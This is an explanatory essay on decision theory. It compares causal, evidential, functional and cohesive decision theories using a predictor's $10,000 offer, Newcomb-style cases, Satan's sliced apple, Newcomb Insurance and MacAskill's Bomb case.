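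Agents could instead try to make clashes less harmful. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check by observing what happened. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened between them. They promise to settle the dispute through a "token game", a substitute contest designed to leave both better off than the original would have. They don't have to agree beforehand on who should win.

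This would help two countries that had already committed themselves to incompatible demands. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about how they will play the substitute compared with the original. Suppose the agents dividing $10 arranged to get $1 each after a clash instead of nothing. Both would gain if they otherwise behaved as before. However, because binding would now be less risky, each would bind 75 per cent of the time instead of 60, and each agent's expected payoff would fall from $3.20 to $2.75.

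## Whether it is rational to pay once the money is in hand

Suppose the predictor has paid you and is now asking for the $100. Followers of CDT and FDT can agree that payers finish richer than refusers on average, and that anyone who already has the $10,000 finishes $100 richer by refusing. They disagree about which fact determines whether it is rational to pay.

### The argument from success

The best-known argument for paying has three premises:

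1. With an accurate predictor, payers end up with $9,900 and refusers end up with nothing.
2. Payers and refusers want the same thing and have the same information and abilities. They differ only in how they decide.
3. If people who decide in one way reliably get more of what they all want than people who decide in another way, and nothing else is different, the first way of deciding is more rational.

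It follows that it is rational to decide as payers do and hand over the $100. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question one-boxers put to two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends the argument by comparing decision theorists to pharmacologists, who change one thing at a time and see what happens to the patients. The result depends on what the experimenter changes. If you change only the act and hold the forecast fixed, refusing leaves you with $100 more than paying. If you change the decision theory that people follow, and a 99 per cent accurate predictor examines them, those who follow a theory that requires paying average $9,801 and the others average $100.

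Both experiments are sound, but Greene thinks the second is the better test of rationality. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want. Among people who are equal in those respects, it would be odd if being rational made someone less likely to get what they want.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene judges decision theories only by fair tests, and the offer is a fair test. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, that would be no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug doesn't work.

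Greene also accepts that a person's decision theory can't affect a forecast made before that person was born. In that case, the experiment would test whatever produced the person. So the argument supports paying a predictor that studied you this morning but not one that made its forecast before you existed, whereas under FDT you would pay both.

Greene's argument has a gap even with this morning's predictor. The second experiment shows which theory it is better to have, and a causal theorist can accept that result. Greene also needs to claim that an act is rational whenever the most successful theory recommends it. The causal theorist denies this, because handing over the $100 tomorrow will only make the agent $100 poorer.

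### Being richer than other people with the money

The traditional reply to the argument, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is that irrational people will get rich if someone is good at predicting irrational acts and pays for them in advance. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds this consistent but unsatisfying, since it will persuade only people who already think the act is irrational. Greene adds that the predictor isn't rewarding irrationality as such.

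A causal theorist can make a better reply by comparing only people who received the money. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers meet a predictor that is right about 99 per cent of each group. It gives $10,000 to 990 payers and 10 refusers, and later asks only these recipients for $100. Among them, each refuser finishes with $10,000 and each payer with $9,900. Payers do better overall only because 99 times as many of them received the money. By the time the predictor asks you for the $100, you have already received the $10,000, and paying can't affect whether you did.

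A defender of paying will answer that the 990 payers received the money because the predictor foresaw that they would pay, not by luck. That is true, and it explains why they have the $10,000, but it doesn't yet give them a reason to pay the $100.

Agents who follow EDT also do not always do better than agents who follow CDT. Meacham discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you place each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

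A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7. A follower of EDT always backs the Red Sox, because she prefers to win $2 if she hears that she will win and to lose only $1 if she hears that she will lose. She expects to lose $7. Followers of both theories get nothing from the $10,000 offer, so the argument from success gives the most support to theories that rank whole policies. The policy of always backing the Yankees gains $7, and the policy of paying the predictor gains $9,900.

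Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, objects that a policy's success depends on which predictors you are likely to meet. In his case, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but someone who would take one box in the original problem gets $1,000, while someone who would take both gets $1,001,000.

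A commenter replies that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, morality and their reputations, so FDT may not be needed to explain why they cooperate. The two cases also differ in that the demon forecasts your choice in some other problem, while the predictor in the offer forecasts the choice you are now making. This makes the offer a better test of how you decide when you face it, though a causal theorist will say you can't affect either forecast.

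### Rational irrationality

A causal theorist can also admit that you should want to be a payer, and still deny that you should pay. This was Parfit's view of such cases. He rejected the second premise of the following argument:

1. Today it is rational to make yourself into someone who will pay tomorrow.
2. If it is rational to make yourself do something, it is rational to do it.
3. So it is rational to pay tomorrow.

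Parfit's counterexample is a man who foils a robber by taking a drug that makes him rave. It is rational for him to take the drug even though his raving is irrational. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues more generally that a theory of rationality can be true even if following it requires you to become disposed to act against it. It might even be best for you to stop believing the theory.

On this view, a follower of CDT should make herself into someone who will pay, if she can do so this morning. Paying tomorrow will be irrational, but being disposed to pay will leave her $9,900 richer.

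Unlike Parfit's drugged man, a payer isn't raving. She knows what she is doing, remembers why she wanted to do it, and can explain her reasons. But people can reason calmly to a false conclusion, so her calmness doesn't show that she is right to pay. Parfit's example refutes the second premise as a general rule. Anyone who thinks the premise holds in the offer needs a reason specific to cases like it, such as Gauthier's point that the payer is still better off than if she had never had the plan.

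Schwarz's comparison of a bound self to an automaton supports a similar distinction. A rational person could hand over the $100 even if it would be irrational to decide to do so, because someone who has bound herself has no decision left to make.

### Paying to escape your own next choice

A follower of CDT neither gains nor loses anything from the offer. She can say that she made the best of a poor position. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which she couldn't say this.

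A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. A box he buys contains $3 only if she was wrong, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses an average of 25 cents by buying it, whereas he would lose nothing by buying neither.

According to CDT, he should buy a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first or the second box, and let p₀ be his probability that she expected him to buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. He treats the contents as fixed and calculates that that box is worth at least $1.50, a gain of at least 50 cents. Once he has paid, his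 choice is evidence that the box is probably empty.

Now suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday. He judges that purchase as he would a stranger's and expects it to lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

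Even if a causal theorist doubts that anyone could predict him this well, a seller who was right only 51 per cent of the time could still make a profit by putting $2.02 in the boxes. People seem to be predictable enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a computer program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost. Tossing a coin would make the buyer harder to predict, but CDT always rates at least one box at least as highly as the coin, and the seller could empty the boxes if she saw him toss one.

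This is a stronger objection to CDT than the offer is, because the buyer could have left with everything he came with. A causal theorist may still say that the Monday buyer is in trouble because he cannot control what he does on Tuesday.

### The sliced apple and the Binding Principle

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend CDT in this way in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Each offer takes Satan half as long as the last, so he finishes within two minutes. A whole apple is worth 1 to Eve. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her.

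Taking the first piece makes no difference to whether Eve is expelled, because one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. If she is sure that taking it won't influence her later choices, taking it leaves her half an apple better off, whatever she does afterwards. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and finishes with −9. She would have had 0 by refusing them all and very nearly 1 by stopping after a hundred.

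If Eve chose all her pieces at once, she wouldn't have to take every one. No choice would be best, since she could always add another piece, but she could sensibly pick some large number. When the offers come one at a time and she can't bind herself, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take each piece, even if she knows how it will end. They imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37.

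Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve lacks a useful ability, to bind herself at the start to taking, say, the first million pieces and no more, but they don't think she is irrational. She might seem to have broken a further rule of rationality that applies to whole sequences of choices. They reply that such a rule would never affect what she does, because she is always deciding about one particular piece.

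Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. In the offer, a follower of CDT who can bind herself this morning gets $9,900, and one who can't gets nothing. According to the principle, the second agent's loss is no objection to CDT.

But the principle doesn't excuse CDT's failure when the forecast comes before the chance to bind. A follower of CDT could then bind herself but won't, because it is too late to affect the forecast, so she gets nothing. A follower of EDT would bind herself, because doing so would be good news about the forecast. Meacham makes the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the chooser is born. The Binding Principle therefore excuses EDT's failures but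 only some of CDT's, which is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists.

Being able to bind himself doesn't help the buyer of the boxes either. If he could do so on Monday, he would treat Sunday's prediction as fixed and commit to buying whichever box he thought more likely to contain the money. He would expect to gain at least 50 cents but would lose 25 cents on average.

### Meacham's case against the principle

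Meacham thinks we should reject the Binding Principle, because giving Eve the power to bind herself puts her in a different decision problem. Even if she would be fine in that problem, the advice she gets in her own is no better.

He compares the principle to one about tossing coins. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Under CDT, as soon as you expect to go to one city, you have reason to prefer the other. If you had a coin whose result Death couldn't foresee, you could toss it and survive half the time. Few people would conclude from this that CDT's advice to travellers without such a coin is beyond criticism. Omniscience would also help the traveller, but nobody thinks a decision theory needs to work only for omniscient agents.

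In Reed Richter's longer version, the traveller starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. He wastes four of his last hours going to and fro. He could have avoided this by binding himself to one city, but also by following a different theory.

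Meacham suggests that people find the Binding Principle attractive because they confuse it with a weaker claim, that a loss doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. He accepts the weaker claim, but it doesn't excuse CDT, because other theories do avoid these losses. He constructs one, "cohesive decision theory", in which the agent finds the strategy for all possible situations that would have been best according to her initial beliefs, then follows it in the situation she is in. This theory permits Eve to stop after some finite number of pieces, and it can require you to pay the predictor even without a device to bind you.

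Telling someone that she should have bound herself in advance doesn't help her if she didn't. Schwarz is more sympathetic to Arntzenius and colleagues, and is inclined to agree that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle what an agent who lacks this ability should do.

Cohesive decision theory also has odd results. Meacham admits it implies that an alcoholic should go to the bar even if she expects to drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Greene finds a different problem: in the causal version, what an agent should do depends on how likely it seemed, before she had any evidence, that she was living before the forecast rather than after it. With a perfect predictor, paying is sure to come out as the best strategy in the offer only if that probability is above about 1 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone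 could work it out.

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out that Eve is as easy to exploit as someone with circular preferences, although her preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if binding and similar solutions fail, it is invalid to infer that people are irrational from the fact that others can pump money out of them. If so, a causal theorist could admit that CDT leads to foreseeable losses and deny that this makes it wrong.

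### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed also challenges CDT by asking whether causal theorists can justify their own best argument. That argument relies on the rule that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. Under this rule, you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and keep the $100 in the offer. Ahmed argues that whatever supports the rule for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and that CDT violates it for sequences.

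His example, which Schwarz analyses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, is called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 only if the predictor expected you to take that box alone. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. You are almost certain that it was right.

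| What you do | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When you choose your boxes, you know you will later bet that the predictor was right, because you trust it. If you think it expected you to take one box, taking one is worth $125 and taking both is worth $25. If you think it expected you to take both, taking both is worth $25 and taking one loses $75. Under CDT, you therefore take the number of boxes you think it expected.

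But the fourth row is $50 better than the first in both columns, and the second row is $50 better than the third in both, as you knew before you started. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists can't appeal to the rule against choosing an act they know is worse while accepting a sequence of acts they know is worse.

Schwarz's reply rests on his view that you control only your present choice. The rule for single acts is to make the most of the situation you are in, but moving from the first row to the fourth means changing both the boxes and the bet. You choose the boxes before you bet, so no single choice can change both.

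The "worse" sequence also needn't leave you poorer than other people. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box and bet that it was right gain $123 on average, while people who take both and bet that it was wrong lose $23. The first row is worse only in the causal theorist's sense, which compares the options with the forecast held fixed. The example therefore supports a charge of inconsistency against CDT, but it isn't another case in which CDT's followers end up poor.

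Schwarz's answer to that charge is coherent, but it makes CDT's advice depend on whether you control the two acts together, even when you learn nothing between them and your goals stay the same. If you made both choices at once, CDT would no longer allow you to bet that the predictor was right. Schwarz accepts this. He also describes a variant in which you can toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee. The only plan you could rationally choose in advance would then be to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, but under the version of CDT he prefers, you would take one box and bet that the predictor was right.

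### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill begins his objection to FDT with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. Once you have the $10,000, that means keeping the $100.

A follower of FDT has to reject the principle. This may not seem much of a sacrifice if we consider only the offer, but the stakes are much higher in MacAskill's Bomb case. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe,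 so nobody will ever learn what you did.

FDT recommends Left. If your procedure returns "Left" on seeing a bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and did not place the bomb, so you save $100. If you value your life at $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs you 10,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, far less than a cent, while a policy of taking Right costs you $100. Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. However, you are choosing after you have seen the bomb, when taking Left means dying.

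MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT. Schwarz calls the recommendation "insane" and thinks the problem lies in the question an FDT agent considers. According to Schwarz, she considers what would happen if taking a box were the right choice according to FDT, rather than what would happen if she took it. In the Bomb case, she would burn if she took Left, but if Left had been the right choice according to FDT, there would probably have been no bomb.

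One defense of FDT, given in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, is that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, so someone who takes Left should almost never find a bomb there. That is correct, and it is why Left is the better policy, but it doesn't help someone who has already found a bomb there.

Other defenders accept that this person burns. According to Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, they describe her as the one unlucky case, whose choice benefits a vast number of other versions of her. Schmied notes that the story doesn't establish that those other versions exist. Without them, she is like someone who made a sensible bet and lost, except that she can still refuse to pay.

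A third answer is that she may be a simulation in the predictor's model, and that taking Left would then keep the bomb out of the real box. A causal theorist would not be persuaded, because causal theorists treat the chance of being real as independent of the choice. If she values her life at $10 million, Right is the better choice as long as the chance that she is real is more than about one in 100,000. Schmied also gives a version of the case in which the predictor doesn't need to simulate anyone.

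The case stipulates that the person trusts what she has been told about the predictor, and FDT still tells her to take Left. In real life, doubt about the predictor would be an excellent reason to take Right, since a mistake about its accuracy is far more likely than an error that happens once in a trillion trillion times. People may feel horror at taking Left partly because they find it hard to imagine trusting the predictor that much.

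The Bomb case is good evidence against following FDT everywhere, but weaker evidence against paying the $100. Someone who has received the $10,000 is where payers can expect to be, and she finishes $9,900 ahead if she pays. People who would take Left on seeing the bomb almost never face that choice, but one who does face it dies. Gauthier's revised test permits paying but not taking Left, since only the payer is still better off for having had her plan. Guaranteed Payoffs rules out both, so someone who rejects FDT because of that principle also has to refuse to pay the $100.

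### Commitment without rational payment

In a post that was online by July 2026, Schmied tries to reconcile the two positions. He suggests that FDT and UDT belong to "commitment theory", which studies what it would have been good to commit yourself to, rather than to decision theory, which studies which act is rational. Keeping the $100 can then be rational under decision theory, while under commitment theory you should become someone who pays it, by making the "great commitment".

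This is close to Parfit's view, extended from particular cases to a general policy. Schmied describes commitment theory as the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational. He thinks people can do this by ordinary means, such as telling themselves at night to get up early, which makes them get up in the morning. The chooser he imagines in the Bomb case reaches for the Right box in tears, but can't take it because he would hate himself for betraying his past self.

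That scene makes taking Left easier to understand, but it also changes the problem, because hating himself would be a penalty, like losing a deposit. In the $10,000 offer you care only about money, so the commitment would have to hold without any penalty, and the doubts about resolutions apply again.

A commenter on the post, evidently Wei Dai, objects that the truce gives up the question of what "rational" means. He does not want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant theory, on which we should always do what is rational. He also worries that winning people over with a compromise could leave the concept of rationality more confused.

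Schmied replies that rationality might have two parts, one for acts and one for commitments, and that the proposal is mainly meant to start a conversation. In the introduction to his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he says the full case for these theories depends on metaphysical claims, which he goes on to defend.

Dai is right that Schmied's proposal leaves a question open. Two people could accept all of commitment theory and still disagree about whether someone who has the $10,000, and is free to change her mind, has any reason to hand over the $100. A follower of FDT would say she does. Schmied's proposal supports only the claim that it would have been good to make sure she paid.
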